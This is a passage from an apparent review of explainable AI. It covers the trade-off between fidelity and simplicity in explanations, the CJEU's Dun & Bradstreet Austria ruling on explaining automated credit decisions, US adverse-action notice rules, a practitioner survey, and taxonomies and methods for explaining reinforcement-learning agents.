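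Earlier experiments reviewed by Baer and colleagues had conflicting results on whether fidelity matters to people. When participants identified birds with an AI's help, deliberately wrong explanations made them less accurate, especially non-experts. But several studies that compared real heat-map methods on photographs found no clear link between computed fidelity scores and how well people did. These null results don't show that fidelity is unimportant, because the differences between real methods were often small, the heat maps also differed in complexity and appearance, and in some of the tasks people could probably recognise the picture without any explanation. The bird study measured how well people and the AI classified birds together, so wrong explanations could have lowered the score by changing how much people trusted the AI, without affecting their understanding of it.

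People's preferences among explanations are an even weaker guide to fidelity. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews. They instructed a language model to classify reviews and justify its answers with the cues from the interviews, such as contradictions or a pushy tone. In a separate study, 166 people compared these written explanations with reviews in which a different method had highlighted influential words.

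The written explanations averaged +1.31 for understandability and +1.22 for trust on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (writing much better). Participants often found the highlighting arbitrary. But the ratings for understandability and satisfaction were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), so the study may have largely measured one general preference.

Naveed and colleagues did not measure fidelity, and their instructions did not ensure that the stated reasons were the ones that produced the classification. The explanations may have been popular because they repeated what people already believed about fake reviews. That would make them plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, whether or not they were faithful.

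### Complex algorithms that people can predict

A model can be very complicated inside and still behave in a way that people find easy to predict. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that people can do so if an algorithm meets three conditions:

- Its concept is available, meaning that it comes to mind easily.
- It is compact, meaning that people can hold it in mind as a single idea.
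- It is aligned, meaning that people and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way.

They tested this with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X, with about 50 people per algorithm. Participants saw a ranked feed but no description of the rule behind it. They practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. These are five of the algorithms:

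| What the algorithm ranks by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severe toxicity, as scored by a deep-learning model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commas as a share of punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best or worst writing first, depending on the number of likes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of likes, with random noise added | Yes | Yes | No |

Average accuracy was 85% for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the other twenty. Guessing would give 50%. The least predictable of the five reached 79.6%, and the most predictable of the other twenty reached 61.6%.

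People predicted the toxicity ranking far better than the comma ranking, even though a short program can count commas and scoring toxicity takes a large neural network. The number of parameters or steps in a computation is therefore a poor measure of how hard its behaviour is to understand. The result also illustrates a limit of Suzuki and Wang's theorem, which takes into account the length of an explanation but not what readers already know. The explanation "The most toxic posts come first" is short because readers already know roughly what "toxic" means.

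Part of the theory is nearly true by definition, since people who think of the right concept, can hold it in mind and apply it as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm well. The finding that failing a single condition usually brought people close to guessing is more informative, but it needs some care because random noise limits how well anyone could predict. The researchers also decided which algorithms met each condition. Only five met all three, so the result may not extend to every other algorithm that does.

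The test was easier than using a real feed. All the posts were about politics, and each pair contained one the algorithm ranked very high and one it ranked very low. The study included few algorithms that platforms use, and none that adapt to the individual user.

Participants had to infer each rule from examples, so the experiment didn't test explanations directly, but it suggests where they could help. People whose description fully matched the real rule predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly, so the main difficulty was finding the rule. Telling people that a feed counts commas would probably remove that difficulty. A rule that combines several unrelated measures might still be too hard to apply, even when described, and no description would let people predict random noise.

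When people couldn't find the rule, they tended to rely on familiar ideas. Of those whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44% thought it used them. By Popowski and colleagues' criteria, the "peak or valley" rule in the heat-map experiment was compact but probably not available, which may be why many people failed to find it even with perfect highlighting.

Good predictions also don't prove that someone has found the real rule. One participant ranked shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, reposts and views. For the algorithm that ranked by likes, a theory based on replies, reposts or views would have given the same answer for every pair. In the heat-map experiment, 9 of the 23 people who predicted well at full correctness described the wrong pattern, though some may have struggled to put what they had learned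 into words.

These participants resemble a surrogate that matches a model's outputs but computes them differently. Their theories work only while the correlations hold. If short posts stopped doing well, the participant who relied on length would start making mistakes without knowing why.

A correct general description can still be too coarse for some users. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a feed that ranks by engagement and moves inappropriate content down. That description may be enough for someone browsing for entertainment, but someone who wants to post about past self-harm to reach others in recovery needs to know exactly what the algorithm classifies as inappropriate.

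## What a court and practitioners ask of an explanation

How much a person needs to know about an algorithm can also be a legal question. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she wasn't creditworthy. She wanted to know how the firm had reached this result, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the court's judgment, sets out what firms must tell people in her position.

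### A refused phone contract

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person significantly affected by a company's purely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and can usually contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

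Dun & Bradstreet told the customer, whom the judges call CK, that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. It argued that trade secrecy protected everything else. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that CK still couldn't understand how the firm had arrived at her score. The firm gave her nothing more. The Vienna city authorities thought it had already done enough and declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went back to court.

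The explanation also seemed wrong. The information CK received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced the score
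- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

She could have used these to recalculate her score. If everyone aged 25 to 34 got the same value, for example, she would know that being 30 instead of 28 had made no difference. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation against other cases.

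The two sides had therefore proposed explanations from opposite ends of the trade-off. "Equal weighting" is about as simple as an explanation can be, but it didn't fit the refusal. Many customers would struggle to use the expert's list, though it would probably have been faithful.

### What the court decided

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". The explanation must therefore have both fidelity ("actually applied") and simplicity ("concise" and "intelligible"). The judges did not say which should give way if the two conflict. They added that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

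The judges arrived at this partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions ask for "useful" information and the Romanian for "relevant" information. The English "meaningful" can suggest both that people can understand the information and that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary.

The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Both could be perfectly faithful, so the judges rejected them only because they weren't simple enough. They reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision, which people can't properly do if they don't understand the reasons for it. They ruled out only the "mere communication" of a complex formula, so a company may still attach one to a plainer explanation. A formula short enough to read,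 like the three-condition rule for predicting re-arrest, might be acceptable by itself.

The court held that an explanation must be sound but need not be complete, in the terms Kulesza and colleagues used for their music recommender. It must be true of the system and cover the relevant procedure and principles, but it can leave out the full algorithm. Suzuki and Wang's theorem concerns only complete faithfulness, so it doesn't make the duty impossible to meet. But the court set no limit on how much a company can leave out.

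The official texts differ slightly on what CK should be able to understand. Under the English text of the judgment, she should be able to understand which of her data the firm used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that doesn't bind the court, adds that she should also be able to understand how the firm used them. The wider reading fits better with a duty to explain procedure and principles, since a list of data would explain neither.

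The judges also suggested, but did not require, one possible form of explanation. The Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and needs no formula.

A counterfactual can serve CK's legal purpose even when it is useless as advice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a perfectly faithful counterfactual may be useless in practice if it involves changing a person's age or race. Suppose CK learned that she would have passed with a different address. Even if she couldn't move, she could object to a firm judging her by where she lives.

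### Checking the explanation and keeping trade secrets

The Vienna court asked whether information is "meaningful" only if CK can verify that the firm based its decision on it. The CJEU did not adopt this test. It said that a separate part of the GDPR's right of access covers checking whether the personal data are correct, and also lets CK obtain the credit profile that led to the refusal.

The judges did address the mismatch between that profile and the good score she had received. If the Vienna court confirms the mismatch, Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the two differ and how it obtained the result that counted against her. Explaining a calculation that the phone operator never relied on doesn't satisfy the GDPR.

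Comparing an explanation with the outcome is a useful but weak check. It can expose an explanation that implies approval when the decision was a refusal, but not one that gives the right outcome for the wrong reasons, like Rudin's surrogate that used race to reproduce predictions based on age and criminal history. CK also had only her own case to compare, which is why the expert wanted other people's scores.

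Those scores are other people's data, and the formula may be a trade secret. If a company believes an explanation would reveal either, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule, because authorities and courts have to weigh each case separately.

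This procedure allows different explanations for different readers. A court's expert could study the formula and the comparison scores while CK received a short account, and the expert could then tell the court whether that account was accurate. But the CJEU required only that the authority or court balance the interests. It didn't require a test of fidelity or say how much error an explanation may contain.

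### Refusal notices in the US and a newer EU right

US rules on credit refusals have similar requirements but call for less information. *Comment for 1002.9*, official guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers the notices that lenders must send. It requires fidelity, in that the reasons in a notice must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". On simplicity, it advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

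A lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". But it must put fidelity before plausibility and give the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

A lender cannot pick a reason from a standard form just because it is the closest match. According to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

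The CFPB allows several ways of selecting the reasons, and they can produce different ones. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for her balance and 20 for her income. If people who only just passed average 18 and 25, she falls furthest short on balance, but if all applicants average 15 and 30, she falls furthest short on income. A notice could list both, but a lender that scores ten factors and gives four reasons might send a different list depending on the method, and either list would comply.

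Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score, as on a points-based scorecard. A neural network has no such scores, so its owner would need to produce them with an attribution method and make the choices that method requires.

These requirements remain in force, but in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on applying them to AI, one on refusals based on complex algorithms and the other on the proper use of its sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

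Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a newer right to an explanation. It applies when a decision is based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. People are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. "Clear" and "main" point towards simplicity, but Article 86 has no phrase as explicit about fidelity as "actually applied". *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer federation BEUC, argues that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively, which is also the purpose the CJEU gave the GDPR right.

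The current effect of Article 86 is uncertain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept Article 86 on the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that define these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, so a lender could keep using an older scoring model without taking on this duty. The GDPR right doesn't depend on these dates.

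### What practitioners found difficult

Courts and regulators leave companies to choose a method of explanation. To find out how such choices work in practice, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people who had used explanation methods and asked each about a recent project. Of the 43 who replied, 9 had used only interpretable models. The main results cover the other 34, all of whom had used post-hoc methods. They reported these difficulties, and could choose more than one:

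| Difficulty | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the quality of an explanation | 15 | 44.1% |
| Understanding results or explaining them to end users | 15 | 44.1% |
| Fitting the method into existing work | 13 | 38.2% |
| Having enough computing power or data | 10 | 29.4% |
| Setting the method's parameters | 9 | 26.5% |
| Knowing which method to choose | 8 | 23.5% |
| Finding ready-made software | 4 | 11.8% |

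The sample is too small for precise estimates. Even if the researchers had drawn it at random, 8 people out of 34 would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 40%. It also leaned toward academia, with 24 of the 34 working there and only 6 in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

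Only 10 survey respondents intended their explanations for non-experts, and only 3 mentioned complying with regulations. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how well a company would answer a customer like CK.

The law requires explanations of what a system actually did, so the answers about how people checked their explanations are worrying. Eight people hadn't evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Fifteen people used the most common check, comparing the explanation with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility rather than fidelity. Twelve used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study.

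The nine people who used only interpretable models didn't have to check whether a separate explanation matched the model. Seven of them said the method had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34. But three of the nine still found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users, which suggests that perfect fidelity doesn't remove this problem.

### What this implies for taxonomies

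Taxonomies of explanation methods could help most directly with choosing a method, which was a problem for 8 of the 34 respondents. The respondents mentioned 40 methods, including 16 for feature attribution, and more keep appearing. Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model classify the claims of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, while 11% reported a study with users. The researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them.

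When respondents gave their reasons for choosing a method, 18 said it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 said it was popular. Only 10 mentioned rigorous research. The taxonomies described earlier mostly leave out the considerations these people relied on most, ease of use and popularity. The survey had no question about whether respondents had consulted a taxonomy, so it can't show whether one would have changed their choices.

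Finding the right class of method doesn't resolve the other difficulties. A practitioner who knows LIME's class, for example, still has to choose a neighbourhood width. Speith's proposed decision tree could lead Dun & Bradstreet to a counterfactual, which fits the CJEU's suggestion, but the firm would still have to decide which of CK's data to vary and by how much, and then check that the answer came from the system that had scored her.

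Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend that researchers specify what a method explains and to whom. A guide for practitioners could start with those two questions and add a third, about what the recipient wants to do with the explanation. CK wanted to contest a decision, whereas 18 of the 34 respondents wanted to debug or improve a model. An engineer debugging a model may need dozens of feature scores across thousands of cases, while CK needed a short, accurate account of one case.

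## What the taxonomies leave out for systems that act in sequence

The taxonomies described earlier suit cases like CK's credit assessment, which was a single output from a single set of data. An agent trained by reinforcement learning takes a sequence of actions. Suppose a warehouse robot turns left at a junction and reaches a charger ten steps later. Someone might ask why it turned left, just as CK asked why she was refused credit, but much of the answer may lie outside the data the robot had at the junction.

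One difference is that the robot's actions alter its later inputs. Its camera shows the left corridor only because it turned left, whereas a bank's decision about one applicant normally has no effect on the next applicant's data. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that this link between steps makes it possible to explain an action by what came before it or what it leads to. They add that an action can sometimes only partly determine what follows, since a wheel may slip or another robot may get in the way.

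The reason for an action may also be a reward that arrives much later. The robot's first nine steps towards the charger bring no reward and use up energy. Training also matters in a new way, because an agent learns from experience that its own earlier behaviour produced, whereas a classifier usually learns from a fixed dataset. If the robot had never tried the left corridor during training, it would have had no experience of the charger to learn from.

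Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, on a grid where stepping on ice occasionally brings a large penalty. The agent moves right because it picked up the blue key earlier, the blue lock is some distance to the right, and it prefers a fast route to a safe one. A list of the current state's most important features might include the key, but it would leave out the preference for speed.

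### Six ways to sort the methods

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) was the first survey of the field, according to *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022). Puiutta and Veith sorted 15 methods into a two-by-two table by scope and stage, two dimensions taken from work on classifiers. Three methods appear under both local and global scope. One of them is a surrogate decision tree, which describes the whole policy but also explains a single action through the path that leads to it.

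*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) bases its classes on reinforcement learning itself. It divides 49 papers, chosen as a representative sample of 92, into three groups. "Feature importance" covers the immediate reasons for a single action. "Learning process and MDP" covers the agent's training and its Markov decision process, which formally describes the states, the actions, the rewards and how each action changes the state. "Policy-level" covers long-term behaviour.

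Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that these groups overlap. A policy written as a short program, for example, shows both which features matter now and what the agent will do in the long run. Qing and colleagues instead classify methods by the part of the system explained: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. They assign each method to one class according to its main aim, but the classes still overlap, since a method that splits both the task and the reward into parts would fit two of them.

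Dazeley and colleagues started from a psychological model of how people explain one another's behaviour. In their scheme, the robot perceives that its charge is low. This changes its disposition, meaning its temporary priorities, from collecting parcels to charging. The new disposition gives it the goal of reaching the charger, so it turns left. The scheme also includes outside events, such as a slipping wheel, and social expectations, such as giving way to staff.

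Most existing research fits a much simpler version of the scheme, which includes only perception, action and outcome. The other parts therefore mainly show what researchers have yet to explain. The full scheme also assumes more structure than many agents have. A network that converts states directly into actions may contain nothing that corresponds to a separate goal or disposition, so an explanation that names one needs evidence that the network has it.

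Krajna and colleagues sort methods by how many time steps affect the decision, and describe each by the kind of environment, the kind of policy and the number of agents. The newest survey, Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024. It describes each method by what it explains (a policy, a particular sequence of steps or a particular action) and the form of the explanation (such as a decision tree, a heat map or a forecast of future reward).

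### Why so few works explain sequences

Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 (about 5%) that explain sequences.

These numbers depend partly on how Saulières classified the works. They add up to 279, although the survey has only 238 papers directly about explaining agents, because some papers count under more than one heading and about 30 of the works on policies had other aims, such as better performance. Another 13 works show people a selection of an agent's runs, and Saulières classifies them under policies because the runs summarise the policy. Moving all 13 to sequences would double the count there to 26, still far below the 90 for single actions.

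*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys and found a similar pattern: 192 papers on policies, 105 on actions, 17 on learning, 11 on trajectories and 3 on objectives. This is not independent confirmation, because only one of the surveys, Saulières (2025), had a class for trajectories.

Saulières assumes this is because researchers applied the aims of explaining classifiers to agents, and methods for classifiers mostly explain one decision or the whole model. The work on single actions fits this account, since 32 of the 54 works that score features of the current state use saliency maps and 15 use SHAP or LIME. The work on policies fits less well because it includes 20 works on policies that divide a task into subtasks. Reinforcement learning researchers developed that idea themselves to improve performance.

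Sequences may also be harder to explain than single actions. Krajna and colleagues give several reasons why so few papers explain agents rather than classifiers, including delayed rewards and credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions earned a later reward. They don't compare sequences with single actions, but credit assignment is a problem mainly when explaining how a whole run turned out. The number of alternatives also grows quickly with the length of the sequence. A robot with four possible actions has three alternatives to the action it took at one step, but more than a million alternatives to the sequence it took over ten steps.

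The choice of papers could have lowered the count too. Saulières started from 12 earlier surveys, followed their references and searched Google Scholar. If the earlier surveys had no category for sequences, they may have omitted some of the work on the subject. Saulières also treats explainable planning as a neighbouring field and leaves it out of the counts, although researchers in that field study how to explain plans, which are sequences of actions.

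The counts can't show which of these causes matters most. A lack of user interest seems a less likely cause. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that a passenger in a self-driving car is more likely to ask about the route than about a small change in the steering angle. But there is little evidence about what users want, since only 55 of the 238 papers tested their method in a user study.

### What a feature attribution says about the robot

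Suppose the robot has 12 units of charge left at the junction and uses one per step. The charger is 10 steps to the left. A shelf with a parcel is 3 steps to the right, at a dead end. The robot gets −1 for each step, 15 for collecting the parcel, 20 for reaching the charger and −20 for running out of charge. The run ends when the robot reaches the charger or runs out of charge.

Turning left gives an undiscounted return of −10 + 20 = 10. If the robot turns right, it collects the parcel, but the trip to the shelf and then the charger takes 16 steps. It runs out of charge after 12 of them, for a return of 15 − 12 − 20 = −17.

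Suppose the policy's inputs are the robot's position, its charge and whether there is a parcel on the shelf. If the policy turns left here with probability 0.9, compared with an average of 0.3, a feature attribution might be +0.5 for charge, +0.2 for position and −0.1 for the parcel.

These scores could be perfectly faithful, and they would show an engineer that low charge mattered. But they can't include the charger, which isn't an input because it never moves. They also don't show that the robot would have run out of charge on the other route. A second robot could have exactly the same scores because its designer had rewarded it for keeping left whenever its charge was low.

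Even the explanation "it turned left to reach the charger" could mislead. If somebody moved the charger, this robot would still turn left, because its inputs would be the same. The explanation correctly describes where left turns led during training, but it suggests that the robot checks where the charger is.

The attribution leaves at least eight kinds of question open:

| What is missing | A question about the robot |
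|---|---|
| Expected future | Where is it likely to be in ten steps? |
| Reward | What did it gain and give up by turning left? |
| Environment dynamics | Why would it have run out of charge on the right? |
| Training history | Which experiences made it turn left here? |
| Whole sequence | Which steps decided how the run ended? |
| Goals | Was it heading for the charger or avoiding the shelf? |
| Memory | Did something it saw earlier affect the turn? |
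| Other agents | Would it have turned right if another robot had not been there? |

### Methods that fill the gaps

Cruz and colleagues describe the expected future by having an agent record, during training, how often it succeeds from each state and how many steps that takes. In Milani and colleagues' example of the resulting explanation, one action has an 85% chance of success and the alternative has a 38% chance.

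Reward decomposition shows what the agent gains and gives up. Erwig and colleagues (2018) and Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) used it to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. If the designer splits the reward into types $c$ that people can understand, the expected return splits in the same way:

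$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

For the robot at the junction, assuming its estimates are correct, this gives:

| Reward type | Left | Right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | −10 | −12 | +2 |
| Parcel | 0 | +15 | −15 |
| Battery | +20 | −20 | +40 |
| Total | +10 | −17 | +27 |

The robot gave up a parcel to avoid running out of charge. A shorter version of the method gives only the critical reasons for and against the choice. Here it could leave out movement, since the battery's advantage of 40 alone outweighs the loss of the parcel.

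The $Q$ values are the agent's estimates, so the table can be faithful to the agent even when the agent is wrong about the world. If the robot overestimated the distance to the shelf, the table would contain that error, which would be useful to an engineer. But the designer has to split the reward before training starts, so the method can't easily explain an agent already in use. It also doesn't show how the agent arrived at its estimates.

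Explaining why the right-hand route fails requires a description of the environment. Madumal and colleagues (2020) use a graph of how actions affect features of the state and, through them, the reward. They draw the links by hand and use recorded steps to fit an equation for each link. For the robot, turning right might lead to a longer trip, then an empty battery, and finally the penalty. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, the method keeps explanations simple by showing only the first and last links. The reader would learn that turning right makes the trip longer and that an empty battery brings a penalty, but would have to guess that the longer trip drains the battery.

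Hu and colleagues (2025) trace an action back to the agent's training. For each training record, they compare the change it made to the model's parameters with the change that would make the action more likely. Suppose a model has two parameters, and one record raised the first by 0.2 and lowered the second by 0.1. If the log-probability of turning left rises by 3 per unit of the first parameter and 1 per unit of the second, the record's influence is 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, so it made a left turn more likely. Rachum and colleagues point out that this influence score covers only one round of training. It would miss a record whose main effect was to send the agent down a new corridor, where the agent gathered better experience in later rounds.

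Saulières describes EDGE, a method for explaining whole sequences. It learns to predict the final reward of a run and marks the steps that matter most to that reward. In the robot's run, EDGE would probably rate the turn at the junction as much more important than the steps along the corridor.

Goals are easiest to explain when the designer builds them into the agent. Puiutta and Veith describe a system by Shu and colleagues in which a Minecraft agent carries out instructions such as "stack blue" by using simpler skills for finding, getting and placing blocks. An observer can see which skill is active. For the robot, an active skill called "go to charger" would be much better evidence of a goal than the left turn alone.

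An agent needs memory when its current observation leaves out relevant information. The robot could turn different ways at the junction after seeing identical camera images, depending on whether it passed a sign for the charger 20 steps earlier. Some agents store such information in a recurrent network, which carries numbers forward from one step to the next. Koul and colleagues, and later Danesh and colleagues, convert these networks into diagrams with a limited number of memory states, each labelled with an action.

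Milani and colleagues left out systems with several agents, which add another set of causes to explain. Boggess and colleagues (2023) let a user propose part of a plan for a team of agents. Their program checks whether the team's policy could carry it out and, if not, explains why.

### Counterfactuals for agents

The counterfactual methods for agents that Gajcin and Dusparic reviewed work like those for loan applicants. They find a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this is too narrow, because a counterfactual could also change the agent's goal, its preference between objectives, an outside event or a social expectation. The result could be a different action, plan or policy. Counting changes to features, there are five kinds of change and three kinds of result, which gives 15 kinds of counterfactual.

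They give the example of a passenger in a self-driving taxi that takes a longer route than necessary. A useful explanation would be that the taxi is on its way to pick up someone else and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger first. A counterfactual about road conditions or the car's speed might be true but wouldn't answer the passenger's question.

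A counterfactual state can also resemble the real one but be hard to reach. With 16 units of charge instead of 12, the robot could have collected the parcel and still reached the charger, for a return of 19. If its policy is the best possible, the counterfactual "with four more units, it would have turned right" is simple and true. But to have four more units at the junction, the robot would have to make a 20-step trip to the charger and back. In a chess example from Gajcin and Dusparic, the counterfactual position closely resembles the real one, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. They therefore want methods to measure distance in steps as well as in features.

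Explanations for systems that act in sequence can also look back or look ahead. "If the robot had skipped an earlier detour, it would have had 16 units" identifies a past mistake, while "If it charges first, it can collect the parcel afterwards" gives advice. These two kinds of explanation require different searches for an agent, although they differ only in wording for a classifier.

Gajcin and Dusparic's paper sets out a research programme, so it doesn't show that people understand these explanations better. In a survey, Saulières reports that Gajcin and Dusparic introduced a method in 2024 for finding counterfactual states that the agent can reach through its own actions. The survey lists only five works on counterfactual states and six on counterfactual sequences.

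### Explaining a named behaviour

Some patterns don't show up in any single action or run. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of queries. Nothing is wrong with the song itself, so explaining one recommendation would be pointless. Explaining the whole policy would be too broad, because the explanation would also cover everything else the recommender does.

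They propose that users define the behaviour they want explained as a number. A behaviour measure is any function

$$m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies, and a higher value means that a policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the robot, $m$ could be the average probability of turning left over a stored set of junction observations with low charge. If the probabilities for three such observations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, then $m$ is 0.7. Subtracting the average for observations with full charge, say 0.1, gives 0.6, which measures how much more often the robot turns left when its charge is low.

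Rachum and colleagues argue that existing methods could explain such a number with few changes. Hu and colleagues' method could find the training records that raised it, a method based on Shapley values could divide it among the features the robot observes, and a third could search for the smallest change to the policy that would lower it. Rachum and colleagues haven't implemented any of these, so there are no explanations to evaluate yet.

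They did define a measure for a simulated car, using six hand-picked situations in which the car's action led to a crash two steps later. During training, the car first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping right. Later it sped up and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalties. They found this explanation by looking at the rewards, without using the measure.

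A behaviour measure is simple, but it can misdescribe a policy because it depends only on action probabilities in the chosen observations. If those observations show a car 20 metres behind another, a policy that overtakes at 10 metres could get a low score for overtaking. The measure also doesn't include what happens after an action. The crashes affected the car's measure only because the researchers had picked situations that ended in a crash.

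### Do the old dimensions still apply?

A policy that takes in a state and returns an action has the same form as a classifier, so the older distinctions still make sense. SHAP is post-hoc, model-agnostic and local when applied to the robot's left turn, just as it is when applied to a loan decision. Saulières keeps the distinctions between ante-hoc and post-hoc and between model-agnostic and model-specific as part of the "how" question. On this view, the older schemes are valid for agents but incomplete.

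The table shows how four surveys label three methods. The first two surveys use the old dimensions, and the other two use classes designed for agents.

| Method | Puiutta and Veith | Gajcin and Dusparic | Milani and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | Local and global, post-hoc | Global, post-hoc | Feature importance | Policy |
| Reward decomposition | Global, post-hoc | Local or global, post-hoc | Learning process and MDP | Action |
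| Causal graph | Local, post-hoc | Local, post-hoc | Learning process and MDP | Action |

All three methods have labels under the old dimensions, but a reader can't tell from those labels that one method is about rewards and another about the environment. The newer classes give more detail about the subject of an explanation, but they conflict. Milani and colleagues put surrogate trees under the reasons for single actions, while Saulières puts them under policies.

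Two existing terms also need adjusting. "Post-hoc" is an odd label for reward decomposition, because the designer has to set it up before training. "Local" is ambiguous for an agent, because a nearby state could be one with similar features or one a few steps away. An explanation of a ten-step run isn't clearly local or global, so taxonomies need extra scope categories for a run and for a named behaviour.

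None of the newer schemes uses fidelity or simplicity to classify methods, and neither do most of the general ones. Milani and colleagues discuss fidelity and mental effort as ways to evaluate explanations, but Saulières found that only 55 of the 238 papers compared their explanations with those of another method for agents.

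## How faithful a simple account of an agent's policy can be

A surrogate such as a decision tree can match the warehouse robot's policy in nearly every state and still describe the robot's runs badly, because each move affects what the robot sees next.

### How small errors grow over a run

Suppose a surrogate picks the same action as the robot's policy on 99% of steps, and its errors are independent. Its chance of completing 100 steps without a deviation is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 99.9% agreement, the chance is about 90%. The 99% figure applies until the first deviation, because the surrogate is in the same states as the policy would be. After that, the surrogate may be in a part of the warehouse where nobody has measured its agreement with the policy.

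How much this matters depends on what an engineer uses the surrogate for. If the engineer watches the real robot and uses the tree to predict each next move, the tree will be wrong about once in 100 steps, however long the run, because the robot's own policy determines which states it visits. To predict where the robot will be after 100 steps, the engineer has to feed each predicted move into the next prediction, so one error can make the later predictions wrong.

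Researchers worked out the mathematics for imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. A surrogate for a policy is such a program, with the policy as its expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved in another paper. Let a run have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be a policy's expected total cost. If the imitator $\hat\pi$ differs from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, then

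$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Roughly, the chance of at least one error in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$, and an error can add at most 1 to the loss on each later step, or at most $T$ in total, so the bound is $T^2\epsilon$. Doubling the length of a run quadruples the bound. With 100 steps and 99% agreement, the bound is 100, which is the maximum possible loss for any policy, so 99% agreement guarantees nothing. With 99.9% agreement, the bound is 10.

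This is a worst case, and a robot that drifts slightly off its line and steers back may lose almost nothing. But Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems the loss does grow with the square of the run's length. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. If the program is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, it makes 1 mistake in 100 steps on average. If it has to rely on its own previous output, the formula gives an average of about 29.

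### Learning from the surrogate's own states

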